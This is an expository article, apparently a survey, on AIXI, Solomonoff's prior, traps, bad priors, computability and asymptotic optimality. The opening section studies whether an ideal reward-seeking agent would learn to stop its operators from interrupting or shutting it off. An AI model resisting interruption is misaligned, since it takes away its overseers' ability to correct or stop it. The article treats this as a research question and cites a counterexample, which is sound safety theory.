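# AIXI and asymptotically optimal agents: what uncomputable learners show about exploration, interruption and oversight

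## Agents, environments and value

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that learns, by trial and error, to act well in a world it initially knows nothing about. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000, and it is the best known of a family of idealised agents with unlimited memory and computing time. Nobody can build such an agent, but its mistakes must come from the problem of learning itself rather than from a shortage of computing power, and mathematicians can prove theorems about that problem.

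One question in the theory is whether an agent that could learn any computable world perfectly would learn to stop people from switching it off. An agent that works for reward, and earns less of it while it is off, seems to have a reason to do so. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom both raised this worry about very capable machines. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong replied with a counterexample, an ideal agent that comes to behave optimally, on average over time, in every deterministic computable environment but does not learn to prevent its operator from interrupting it. How far this result answers the worry depends on what "optimal", "environment" and "computable" mean in the proof.

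### The interaction cycle

The setting is reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from a numerical reward. Time runs in discrete steps that continue forever. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot. Its actions are the movements of its motors and the data it sends over a network, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

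Rewards can be rare. In a chess example from *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012), the agent receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The theory usually assumes rewards between 0 and 1, and any bounded rewards can be rescaled to that range without changing the best course of action. The theory also assumes a finite set of possible actions and observations. Together with discounting, these assumptions guarantee that a best course of action exists.

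Three definitions carry everything that follows:

- A history is the sequence of all actions, observations and rewards so far.
- A policy is a rule that gives the next action, or a probability for each action, after any history.
- An environment is a rule that gives the next observation and reward, or a probability for each, after any history and action.

A policy in this sense fixes in advance a response to every possible history, so it already contains all the learning the agent will ever do. When the agent learns, its policy stays the same and only the history it responds to grows. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that a single policy can behave one way on histories of fewer than 100 steps and quite differently on longer ones, or can adapt its actions to what the history reveals about the world.

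The model also places the agent outside its environment. The agent affects the environment only through its actions, and the environment affects the agent only through observations and rewards. Leike calls this a dualistic model and notes that it fits a chess program well. It fits a robot less well, since the robot's own computer is part of the world and can break.

### General environments

Most reinforcement learning theory concerns Markov decision processes, in which the agent sees the current state and the next state depends only on that state and the agent's action. Work on these usually also assumes that there are finitely many states and that the agent can recover from any mistake. A "general" environment need not satisfy any of these assumptions.

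Most video games are fully observable, meaning that everything that matters is on the screen. A shopper in a supermarket, to use Leike's example, cannot see which items are missing at home and has to remember them. A player who loses a video game can also start again, so a learning program can recover from any mistake. A robot that drives off a cliff may be destroyed before it can learn from the mistake. Environments that always allow recovery are called ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other.

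Cohen and colleagues describe a general environment that is simple to state but far from the textbook case. It gives the agent no observations. It gives a reward of 1 if the agent's action is the word "prime" or "composite" and that word correctly describes the number of the current step, and a reward of 0 otherwise. No finite set of states can represent this environment, because the primes never settle into a repeating pattern. An agent that works out the rule can get full reward at every step from then on.

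Standard learning algorithms for finite problems rely on visiting each state many times and averaging what happened. This method fails in general environments, where the agent's state is its whole history. The history gets longer with every step, so the agent never returns to the same state. It also cannot restart, so it must find regularities within a single history.

Cohen and colleagues argue for giving up assumptions such as that every mistake is reversible, even though they make the mathematics much easier. An algorithm that assumes normally distributed noise often does only slightly worse when the noise has another distribution. But an algorithm that assumes every mistake is reversible may fail catastrophically when some are not, and its design does not account for catastrophe. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) observe in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that people increasingly deploy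 AI agents in settings where the traditional assumptions fail.

Much of the work on AIXI's relatives keeps two restrictions. The first is that environments are deterministic, so each history and action has exactly one possible response. This simplifies learning because one wrong prediction rules out a candidate environment permanently, whereas an unlikely observation only makes a stochastic candidate less credible. Lattimore and Hutter adopt this restriction in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) for simplicity and because the deterministic case is already hard enough to be interesting.

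An environment is computable if some computer program can work out its responses. Lattimore and Hutter defend restricting attention to computable environments on philosophical grounds. They appeal to the Church–Turing thesis, which cannot be proved but is widely accepted. It says that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can carry out any procedure that intuitively counts as a computation. A stronger version says that the universe itself is computable, perhaps with the help of random noise. Leike adds that the current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable, and that a physical system of finite volume and energy can hold only a finite amount of information. If the stronger version is right, the class of computable environments, with chance allowed, includes every environment an agent could meet. Theorems about the narrower class of deterministic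 computable environments may not hold in a noisy world.

### Value and the effective horizon

An agent that lives forever can collect an infinite total of reward, and infinite totals are useless for comparing policies. Discounting solves this by giving later rewards less weight. With geometric discounting, each step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by a fixed number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. The value of a policy from a given history onward is then

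V = (1 − γ) Σ γ^k r = (1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and so on. Where chance plays a part, value means the expected size of this sum. The optimal value is the highest value that any policy could obtain from the same history in the same environment.

The factor (1 − γ) makes the weights add up to 1. As Kim and Lee (2026) note in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, values therefore lie between 0 and 1, as rewards do. An agent that receives 0.5 at every step, for example, has a value of 0.5. Orseau and Armstrong leave the factor out, so values in their examples can be as high as 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ) converts these to the scale used here.

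With γ = 0.9, the next reward has weight 0.1, the one after it 0.09, and the third 0.081. Suppose an agent can either receive 0.5 at every step, or receive nothing for a while and then 1 at every step afterwards. Waiting six steps is worthwhile because its value is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, but waiting seven reduces the value to about 0.48. The discount factor therefore determines how long an agent can forgo reward, for example to run an experiment, before the later gain no longer makes up for it.

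The effective horizon is the number of future steps needed to carry all but a chosen small share of the weight. The weight beyond the first H steps is γ^H, so the horizon is the smallest H for which γ^H is no larger than the chosen share. For γ = 0.9 and a share of 1%, the horizon is 44 steps, because 0.9⁴³ is about 0.0108 and 0.9⁴⁴ is about 0.0097. For the same share, it is 459 steps with γ = 0.99 and 7 with γ = 0.5.

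If two policies lead to the same rewards for the length of the effective horizon, their values differ by at most the share of the total discount weight that falls after that horizon. Many proofs about these agents rely on this bound. To find the value of a course of action to within 0.01, an agent with γ = 0.9 needs to follow it for only 44 steps.

Under geometric discounting the horizon is the same at every age, but it can grow under other kinds of discounting. Lattimore and Hutter consider weights of 1/(k(k + 1)) for the reward at step k of the agent's life. The 99% horizon at step t is then 99t steps, which is 990 at step 10 and 99,000 at step 1,000. They think a growing horizon is reasonable because people generally become less short-sighted with age, and they show that it affects which kinds of optimality any agent can achieve. Orseau and Armstrong's theorem uses geometric discounting,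 so the horizon there is constant.

### Traps

A trap is a situation from which no later action can restore the value that the agent has lost. The smallest example has two actions:

- "Work" pays 0.5 each time, as long as the agent has never jumped.
- "Jump" pays 0, and so does every action after it.

Before any jump the optimal value is 0.5. After a jump it is 0, and every policy achieves it. Oddly, this means that an agent in a trap meets any standard that compares it with the best policy *from the history it has reached*, since nothing it could do would be better. Lattimore and Hutter call such an inescapable state "hell" and say that the problem seems unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments where mistakes can't be undone.

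Traps are hard to avoid because they don't always look like traps. Consider a second world in which "jump" gives a reward of 1, as does every action after it. An agent that has only ever worked has the same history in both worlds, including rewards, so no amount of computation on that history can distinguish them. If the agent never jumps, it forgoes half the attainable value forever in the second world, but if it jumps, it loses everything in the first. People usually escape this choice because reflexes and upbringing keep them away from cliffs before they try one. An agent that starts with no knowledge can rely only on its prior assumptions or someone else's advice.

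### Computable and uncomputable

A function is computable if some program, given any input, finishes after finitely many steps with the right output. Some well-defined functions are not computable. The classic example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no program answers it correctly in every case, and *Computability and Incompleteness* (Norrish, 2025) gives a short version of the argument. Every program can be given a number. Suppose a program M could tell, for every number n, whether program n halts on input n. We could then write a program N that runs M on its input n and does the opposite, looping forever if M answers "halts" and stopping if M answers "does not halt". N is itself a program, so it has a number, j. When N runs on input j, it loops if M's answer for j is "halts" and halts if M's answer is "does not halt". M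 is wrong either way, so no such M exists.

The agent in Orseau and Armstrong's theorem, a slight modification of Lattimore and Hutter's, faces the same obstacle. It needs to find the first environment on a fixed list that is consistent with its history. To check a candidate, it can run the environment on the recorded actions, compare the responses with the recorded ones, and reject the candidate at the first mismatch. But if the environments are programs, one may give no response, either because it is slow or because it is in an endless loop. The agent may then wait forever, or move on and skip the right environment.

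No algorithm can take an arbitrary list of programs and always find the first one consistent with the recorded responses. Suppose one could. Take any program p and make a list of two programs. The first runs p to its end and then gives the recorded responses, while the second gives them immediately. The search would return the first program exactly when p halts, so it would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

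The list also can't be limited beforehand to programs that always respond, because no program can produce such a list without leaving out some computable environment. Suppose one could. Then we could build a new environment that, at step n, works out what reward the nth environment on the list would give and gives a different one. The new environment is computable and always responds, so it must be on the list, say in position k. At step k, it would then have to give a reward different from its own, which is impossible. Lattimore and Hutter trace the uncomputability of their agent's search to this fact (the agent also needs a supply of random numbers). For a smaller class that a program can list, such as finite-state environments with simple numerical rules, the search always finishes.

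No deterministic, computable policy can succeed in every computable environment. For any such policy, Lattimore and Hutter construct an environment with two actions. The environment runs the policy's program to find which action it will choose, then gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for the other. This environment is computable because the policy is. The policy receives 0 forever, while the optimal value is 1. Lattimore and Hutter do not rule out a successful computable policy that also uses true random numbers, though they think it unlikely that one exists.

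An agent that learns every deterministic computable world has to be uncomputable, at least if it uses no randomness. Its policy is still well defined. It assigns a definite action, or definite probabilities, to every history, just as every program either halts or does not, even though no single method can tell which. One can therefore prove theorems about what the agent does. Hutter describes AIXI as a theory or formal definition more than an algorithm, and Leike reads it as a description of strong AI that leaves out the engineering, rather than a plan for building it. A well-defined agent is enough for Orseau and Armstrong's purpose. If someone claims that any agent able to learn every deterministic computable world must also learn to resist interruption, a single well-defined exception refutes the claim, even if nobody could ever run it.

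## AIXI, the Bayesian agent built on Solomonoff's prior

AIXI combines the prediction rule Ray Solomonoff published in 1964 with ordinary planning by expected reward. Its guarantees depend heavily on one arbitrary choice in its definition. For some years, though, AIXI seemed to be the right way to combine prediction and planning, because each part has a good claim to be the right solution to its own problem.

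### Solomonoff's prior

An agent that knows nothing about its world still has to weigh the possibilities before it can predict anything. Solomonoff's proposal starts from a universal Turing machine, a machine that can run any program, and uses coin flips as the program. Solomonoff's prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x. A particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^−ℓ, so

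M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p)

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x. It counts each program only up to the last bit the machine reads before it finishes printing x, which keeps the total at or below 1.

If some 20-bit program prints ones forever, a run of a thousand ones has a prior probability of at least 2^−20, or about one in a million. A typical patternless string of the same length has no program much shorter than the string itself, so its prior is near 2^−1000. A string's Kolmogorov complexity, K, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hutter traces the idea behind the prior to Epicurus, who kept every hypothesis that fits the facts, and Ockham, who preferred the simplest.

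To predict the next bit, one compares the priors of the two possible continuations. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) recall that on any computable sequence without randomness, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. The choice of universal machine hardly matters, because one machine can run another's programs if a compiler comes first. Switching machines therefore changes this complexity, and with it the bound on errors, only by a constant.

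### From sequences to environments

A sequence unfolds in the same way whatever the observer does, but an agent's actions change what comes next. Hutter therefore weighs environments, which take the actions as input:

ξ(e | a) = Σ w(ν) ν(e | a)

Here a is a series of actions, and e is the series of observations and rewards that follows. The sum runs over all environments ν (nu), and ν(e | a) is the probability of e in environment ν when the agent takes the actions a. The weight w(ν) is usually 2^−K(ν), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. The sum, ξ (xi), is the universal mixture.

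Another definition of ξ is the probability that a program generated by coin flips responds to a with e. The two definitions differ slightly, but for sequence prediction they agree up to a constant factor, according to *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026). Researchers commonly use them interchangeably.

No program can list exactly the environments that always respond, so the mixture also includes environments that may stop responding. It contains every environment whose probabilities are lower semicomputable, which means that a program can compute rising estimates that approach them from below, but without showing how close the estimates are. In such an environment, the probabilities of the possible next responses may add up to less than 1. One can interpret the shortfall as the chance that the world ends or the agent dies, though Leike and Hutter regard it mainly as a technical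 device.

### Learning and planning

After a history h, Bayes' rule multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that it gave to h, then rescales:

w(ν | h) = w(ν) ν(h) / ξ(h)

where ν(h) and ξ(h) are the probabilities of the observations and rewards in h, given its actions. In a deterministic environment ν(h) is either 1 or 0, so learning amounts to striking out every program that the history has refuted. The survivors keep their relative weights.

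For an agent that lives m steps and does not discount, Hutter puts the whole of AIXI in one line. At step k it takes the action

a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] Σ_q 2^−ℓ(q)

where the last sum runs over programs q with U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_mr_m. The symbols have these meanings:

- a_k, o_k and r_k are the action, observation and reward at step k, and m is the last step of the agent's life.
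- U is the universal machine, q is a program for a deterministic environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits.
- Σ_q adds up the weights of all programs that would answer the actions a_1…a_m with exactly these observations and rewards. The past is part of the string, so refuted programs drop out here.
- r_k + … + r_m is the reward still to come.
- Each Σ over o and r averages over what the environment might do, and each max picks the agent's best action at that point.
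- "arg max" returns the action that attains the maximum, rather than the maximum itself.

Sums and maxima alternate because the agent will see each response before it has to choose again. This calculation, called expectimax, resembles a chess program's search, except that it averages over the world's responses instead of assuming the opponent's best reply. The formula also covers noisy environments, since a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones. For an agent that runs forever, a discounted sum of rewards replaces the plain sum, and AIXI is then a policy with the highest value under ξ. If several actions tie, it may take any of them.

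Suppose only two environments are possible, A with a program of 3 bits and B with a program of 5 bits. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which become 0.8 and 0.2 when rescaled to sum to 1. Action 0 gives a reward of 0.5 in both environments. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 in A and 1 in B.

Always choosing 0 earns 0.5m over m steps. Trying 1 first settles at once which environment is real. In A the agent loses one step's reward and then earns 0.5 on each of the other m − 1 steps, while in B it earns 1 on every step. The expected total is

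0.8 × 0.5(m − 1) + 0.2m = 0.6m − 0.4

which is more than 0.5m only if m exceeds 4. With four steps the two plans tie at 2, and with ten the experiment wins by 5.6 to 5.

AIXI therefore explores without any special reward for curiosity, but only when it expects exploration to increase its total reward. In this example, the agent must have more steps left than the ratio of the weights. If B's program had 8 bits, the ratio would be 32 to 1 and the agent would need more than 32 steps, with each further bit doubling that number.

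With geometric discounting and the original ratio of 4 to 1, trying action 1 has a value of 0.4γ + 0.2, which exceeds 0.5 only if γ is above 0.75. A less patient agent never tries it. Since A and B respond identically to action 0, the weights stay at 4 to 1, and if the real world is B, the agent gets only half the attainable reward forever.

### What AIXI achieves

By definition, AIXI is Bayes-optimal, which means that no agent has a higher expected value averaged over environments weighted by the universal prior. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) calls this the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal, and adds that AIXI does not get the highest reward in every individual environment.

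Leike proves a more informative theorem about prediction. For any policy the agent follows and any true environment in the class, the value that the mixture ξ predicts for that policy converges to the true value with probability 1. The true environment starts with some positive weight w, so ξ always gives the actual course of events at least w times its true probability. If ξ kept predicting badly, it would eventually break that bound.

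The theorem covers only the policy the agent follows. In the example with γ = 0.5, the agent correctly predicts a value of 0.5 for always choosing action 0. It also estimates the value of trying action 1 at 0.4. If the world is B, the true value is 1, but the agent never corrects its estimate because it never tries action 1.

Hutter's strongest positive result concerns self-optimising policies, whose value converges to the optimal value in every environment of a class. Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, proves that if any such policy exists for a class, then the Bayes-optimal policy for a mixture over that class is self-optimising too. For a fixed lifetime the proof takes a few lines. Let the gap of a policy in an environment be the optimal value minus the value that the policy obtains there. The Bayes-optimal policy has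 the highest weighted average value, so its weighted average gap is no larger than that of any rival. No gap is negative, so the gap in the true environment μ (mu), multiplied by its weight, cannot exceed the whole average. Therefore

Bayes agent's gap in μ ≤ (1/w(μ)) × (rival's weighted average gap)

If the rival's gap goes to zero in every environment, so does the right-hand side. The discounted version uses the current weights instead of the initial ones, and Hutter shows that the weight of the true environment almost surely does not go to zero.

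The theorem applies, for example, to Markov decision processes with finitely many states in which some policy visits every state again and again. The rival can simply act at random for about m^(2/3) of its m steps, estimate from these how the world works, and then follow the policy that looks best. Its average loss per step shrinks like m^(−1/3), so the Bayes-optimal agent's loss must vanish too. With discounting, the effective horizon has to grow without limit, because an agent whose horizon never grows may never have time to make up the reward it loses during a long experiment. Weights of 1/k² meet this condition, but geometric discounting does not.

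This result does not transfer to AIXI itself, because its mixture covers all computable environments and no policy is self-optimising in so large a class. The two worlds that differ only in what follows a jump show this, since no policy can come close to the best lifetime average in both. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise notes that objective guarantees are hard to prove for a universal agent, which has to do without the usual simplifying assumptions. AIXI also fails to be asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments.

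### Two bad priors

The results so far do not specify which universal machine defines the prior. For prediction, this choice adds at most a constant number of errors, but Leike and Hutter show that no similar theorem can hold for AIXI. A bad prior can distort a predictor only for a while, because the sequence exposes each mistake, but it can lead an agent to avoid the actions that would expose its mistakes.

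Their main construction is the dogmatic prior. Choose any computable policy π, however foolish, and a small threshold ε (epsilon). Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like the universal mixture ξ for as long as the agent does what π would do. After the first departure from π, it pays 0 forever. Because π is computable, ν belongs to the class over which AIXI averages, and the following is a legitimate universal mixture:

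ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything that happens, so no observation can favour one over the other. Their weights stay in the ratio 1 to ε, or 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε) after rescaling. Continuing with π has the same value as it does under ξ. Any other action earns nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. As long as the expected value of π stays above ε, the action that π prescribes is the only optimal one.

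With ε = 0.1, any departure has a value of at most about 0.09, so the agent follows a policy π with an expected value of 0.11, although far better policies may exist. It departs only if the expected value of following π becomes very low. Leike and Hutter give the example of a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI keep to a policy that gets only every third bit right, for an average reward of 1/3, which is less than coin flipping would earn. The exception is an agent that considers only the next reward. It learns to predict the sequence because the prospect of low rewards later doesn't affect its choices.

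The indifference prior requires a finite lifetime of m steps. For an agent with two actions, 0 and 1, Leike and Hutter modify the universal machine so that it reads the first m bits of every program as a mask and flips the agent's action at each step where the mask has a 1. All masks are equally likely, so the environment is equally likely to receive either action at each step, whatever the agent chooses. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward and is optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. This prior is more obviously contrived than the dogmatic one. The modified machine has no programs of m bits or fewer, and the construction no longer works if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same.

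### Pareto optimality and the intelligence score

AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Such a policy would have a higher weighted average across environments, but AIXI's is already the highest.

Every other policy is Pareto optimal too, including one that does nothing. Suppose policy Q did at least as well as policy P in every environment and better in at least one. The two must then choose different actions after some history that both can reach. Leike and Hutter build an environment that reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes P's action and 0 forever if it does not. P does better than Q in that environment, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even if P is not, because its program needs to contain only one finite history and one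 action.

The other claim concerns the Legg–Hutter intelligence score. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 to measure intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In symbols, the score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) V(π, ν)

where V(π, ν) is the value that π obtains in environment ν from the start. This sum equals the value of π under the universal mixture, so AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, provided that the agent and the test use the same prior.

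The ranking can reverse if the test uses a different machine. For a given AIXI, one can define an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever after the first action that AIXI chooses and 1 forever after any other first action. If the test gives this environment a weight of 0.99 and the old mixture 0.01, that AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any policy that starts differently scores at least 0.99. For some machines, a policy of doing nothing scores very close to the maximum. Even if the test stays the same, an AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior scores arbitrarily close to the lowest score that any policy can get.

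Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, and that none of its optimality results is both objective and non-trivial. The theorem about predicting the value of AIXI's own policy still holds, because it applies to every universal prior. The negative results are existence proofs, which show that AIXI performs badly on some universal machines but not how it would behave on a machine that nobody designed to make it fail. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for a single agent, but cites the dogmatic prior as a notable failure.

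### Replies

Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to too little exploration. An agent that discounts future rewards has to start collecting reward early, when it knows almost nothing beyond its prior, and the prior's biases persist because the agent never tests them. One remedy is to make the agent explore even when exploration does not look worthwhile, as Tor Lattimore's BayesExp does. BayesExp's long-run guarantee holds for every choice of universal machine, but the agent must sometimes take actions that it estimates are very likely to be damaging or dangerous.

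Another reply is that the harmful machines are unnatural and AIXI should use a natural one, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". Markus Müller tried weighting universal machines by how easily they simulate one another and looked for a stable distribution, but none exists. Hutter suggested accepting only machines that have a short compiler on some reference machine, and one could also require a short compiler in the other direction.

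The dogmatic prior does fairly well on this test. Leike and Hutter calculate that, for a threshold of 0.01, the compiler that runs the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one needs at most 7 bits. The compiler for the opposite direction needs little more than descriptions of the ordinary machine, the policy and the threshold, which are short if the policy is simple. The indifference prior does worse because its compiler can need as many bits as the agent has steps to live. In any case, the test only moves the arbitrary choice to the reference machine.

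As a more practical remedy, Genewein and colleagues suggest training an approximate universal predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible. Whether this would free a dogmatic agent depends on the data. Records of an agent following π do not change the weights, however many there are, but a single record of an agent departing from π and still earning some reward would rule out the threatening environment. Even so, a sufficiently perverse prior could contain a threat that begins only after the records end.

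### How uncomputable AIXI is

AIXI is uncomputable on every universal machine. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove this by contradiction. Suppose that some program computed AIXI's actions. Then there would be a computable environment that gives reward 0 until the agent first departs from the program and reward 1 forever after. This environment has some positive weight w in the mixture. AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy, so in this environment its estimate of that value falls towards 0. The history remains consistent with this environment, so departing always has an expected value of at least w. AIXI must therefore eventually depart from the program, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

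Uncomputability comes in degrees. A function is limit computable if some program produces an endless series of guesses that converges to the right answer. For the halting problem, a program can guess "never halts", run the program being tested, and change its guess if that program stops. Its final guess is right, but there is no general way to tell when a guess is final. Limit-computable functions are exactly those a machine could compute with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers every halting question. Oracles that answer halting questions about machines with oracles define higher levels of uncomputability. Leike and Hutter argue that a model of a perfect agent should be at least limit computable, because ordinary computers cannot approximate anything above that level.

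AIXI as Hutter originally defined it, with discounting and an endless life, does not meet this standard. On some universal machines even its near-optimal versions are not limit computable. There are two obstacles:

- **Ties.** To follow a fixed rule for breaking ties, the agent must know whether two actions have exactly the same value. Ever closer estimates can reveal a difference but never confirm that there is none. An agent that accepts any action within ε of the best avoids the problem.
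- **Survival.** The original definition counts reward only in futures that go on forever, and the mixture contains environments that may end. Suppose that one action pays 1 and then the world ends, while another pays 0.01 and the world continues without further reward. The original definition prefers the 0.01.

Leike and Hutter remove the second obstacle with a recursive definition of value, which counts every reward the agent receives before the world ends. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* later showed that this recursive value equals a Choquet integral, a generalised average suited to probabilities that do not add up to 1. The table gives how many levels of halting oracle are enough for each version, where 0 means computable and 1 means limit computable.

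| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Original AIXI, endless life | 3 | 2 |
| Original AIXI, finite lifetime | 2 | 1 |
| Recursive AIXI, endless life | 2 | 1 |
| Agent that knows its environment, which never ends | 1 | 0 |

An AIXI with an infinite lifetime and the recursive definition can therefore be limit computable and come within any chosen ε of the optimal value under the mixture. This margin can shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate.

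Hutter had earlier proposed a computable version called AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits and runs each for at most t steps at a time. It accepts a program only if it finds a proof, below a fixed length, that the program never overstates the value of its own policy. It then follows the accepted program that gives the highest estimate. Leike shows that a bad choice of machine can make AIXItl fail too. The modified machine searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and would spoil every program's estimates if it found one. If the axioms are consistent, the search never succeeds and the machine behaves like an ordinary one. But by Gödel's theorem the axioms cannot prove their own consistency, so if AIXItl relies on them for its proofs, it never accepts any program. Leike prefers to stop the limit-computing program after a fixed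 amount of work. The resulting agent is computable and, unlike AIXItl, approaches AIXI as that amount increases.

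## Asymptotic optimality, and why AIXI lacks it

AIXI maximizes expected value under its own prior, but this does not show how well it does in the environment it actually faces. Asymptotic optimality is a standard that does not depend on a prior. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class, it eventually does as well as it could from its current position if it knew the environment.

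### Strong and weak optimality

Lattimore and Hutter define two versions of the standard. Both use the gap between the best attainable value and the value of the agent's own policy. For a policy π in an environment μ, let h_t be the history before step t. Then

gap(t) = V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t)

where V* is the optimal value in μ and V^π is the value of π there.

- A policy is **strongly asymptotically optimal** in a class of environments if, in every environment of the class, gap(t) goes to 0 with probability 1.
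- A policy is **weakly asymptotically optimal** in a class if, in every environment of the class, the average [gap(1) + … + gap(n)]/n goes to 0 with probability 1.

Strong optimality implies weak optimality, but not the other way round. In Leike's example, a slot machine has one arm that pays 0 and another that pays 1, and a policy pulls the bad arm only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. With γ = 0.9, the gap at each of these steps is at least 0.1, however late the step comes, so the policy is not strongly optimal. But each mistake adds at most 1 to the sum of all the gaps, and the policy makes only ten mistakes in its first 1,000 steps. The average gap over those steps is about 0.01, and it keeps shrinking as the policy continues, so the policy is weakly optimal in this environment.

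Weak optimality therefore allows infinitely many serious errors, provided they take up a vanishing share of the agent's time. Lattimore and Hutter admit this definition is less natural than the strong one. They chose it as the weakest standard of its kind that still makes sense, and they believe an agent must be allowed some errors to learn the true environment. Leike also studies optimality in mean, which requires the *expected* gap to go to 0. It allows serious errors forever as long as their probability goes to 0. Neither optimality in mean nor weak optimality implies the other.

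Both values in the gap are conditional on the history that the agent's own actions have produced, so an agent in a trap is, as Cohen and colleagues put it, "(finally) acting optimally". In the world where "work" gives a reward of 0.5 and a single "jump" ends all reward, an agent that jumps at the first step is strongly optimal, because no policy could do better from then on.

Regret is a stricter measure: the total reward an agent forgoes compared with following the best policy from the first step. The jumping agent's regret grows by 0.5 at every step. Because of traps, no agent can keep its average regret near zero in every computable environment. However, Leike proves that the average regret of an agent that is optimal in mean goes to zero if the agent can always recover, so that the effect of past mistakes on reward fades with time, and if its effective horizon grows more slowly than its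 age. Geometric discounting has a fixed horizon, which makes the recovery condition very demanding.

### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

Hutter acknowledged in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that AIXI could not be self-optimising in general, but he conjectured that it was weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, including stochastic ones. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) still listed the sense in which AIXI converges to optimal behaviour as unsolved. A year later, Laurent Orseau refuted the conjecture by showing that a Bayesian agent with a fixed prior can stop exploring too soon.

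A small example from Cohen and colleagues shows how this happens. The agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and counts its steps from 0. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 either gives 0 forever, or gives 0 before some unlocking step i and 1 from step i onwards. The agent's prior assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 never unlocking and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each possible i, which is 1/4 for i = 0, 1/12 for i = 1 and 1/24 for i = 2. The probabilities for all possible i sum to 1/2. The discount factor is 0.9.

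An agent that never tries action 1 has a value of 0.5. If it tries action 1 at step 0, it has a 1/4 chance of receiving 1 forever. Otherwise it loses one step's reward and goes back to action 0, which has a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The expected value of the early test is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875

so never exploring cannot be the Bayes-optimal plan.

Now suppose that the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and receives 0. This rules out every unlocking step up to 100. The prior probability of all later unlocking steps together is 1/204, against 1/2 for "never", and after rescaling these become 1/103 and 102/103. If action 1 never pays, a plan that begins with another test has a value of at most 0.45. In every other case its value is at most 1. Its expected value is therefore at most

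(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455

which is less than the 0.5 that the agent gets without testing. Waiting does not help, because action 0 reveals nothing about action 1 and the probabilities stay where they are. The agent never tests again. If the reward unlocks at step 150, the agent receives half of what it could have had for the rest of time.

A failed test at step m leaves a total probability of 1/(m + 3) for all later unlocking steps. By the same calculation as for step 100, any failure at step 8 or later ends the agent's exploration. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold is step 98. A more patient agent keeps testing for longer, but it also reaches a step after which any failure ends its exploration.

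### Orseau's theorem

The example uses a convenient prior and a short list of possible worlds, but Orseau's theorem covers every Bayesian agent whose mixture gives any positive weight to each deterministic computable environment. The proof in Leike's thesis starts from an environment μ with two actions, "stay" and "leave". Staying gives a reward of 0.5. Leaving at step t starts a detour with no reward, after which the agent is back where it was. The detour is long enough that only a share 1/t of the discount weight remains after it. With γ = 0.9, the detour lasts 44 steps if the agent leaves at step 100, 66 at step 1,000 and 132 at step 1,000,000.

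Suppose that the Bayesian agent, acting in μ, left infinitely often.

1. Whenever it is about to leave at step t, its true value is at most 1/t. At these moments its true value goes to 0.
2. A Bayesian agent learns to predict the value of its own policy. At these moments its expected value must therefore go to 0 as well.
3. The environment μ is deterministic and true, so no observation ever counts against it, and its weight never falls below its prior weight w. Staying forever has a value of 0.5 in μ. The expected value of staying forever is thus always at least w/2.
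4. The agent follows the plan with the highest expected value, so its expected value can never fall below w/2. This contradicts step 2.

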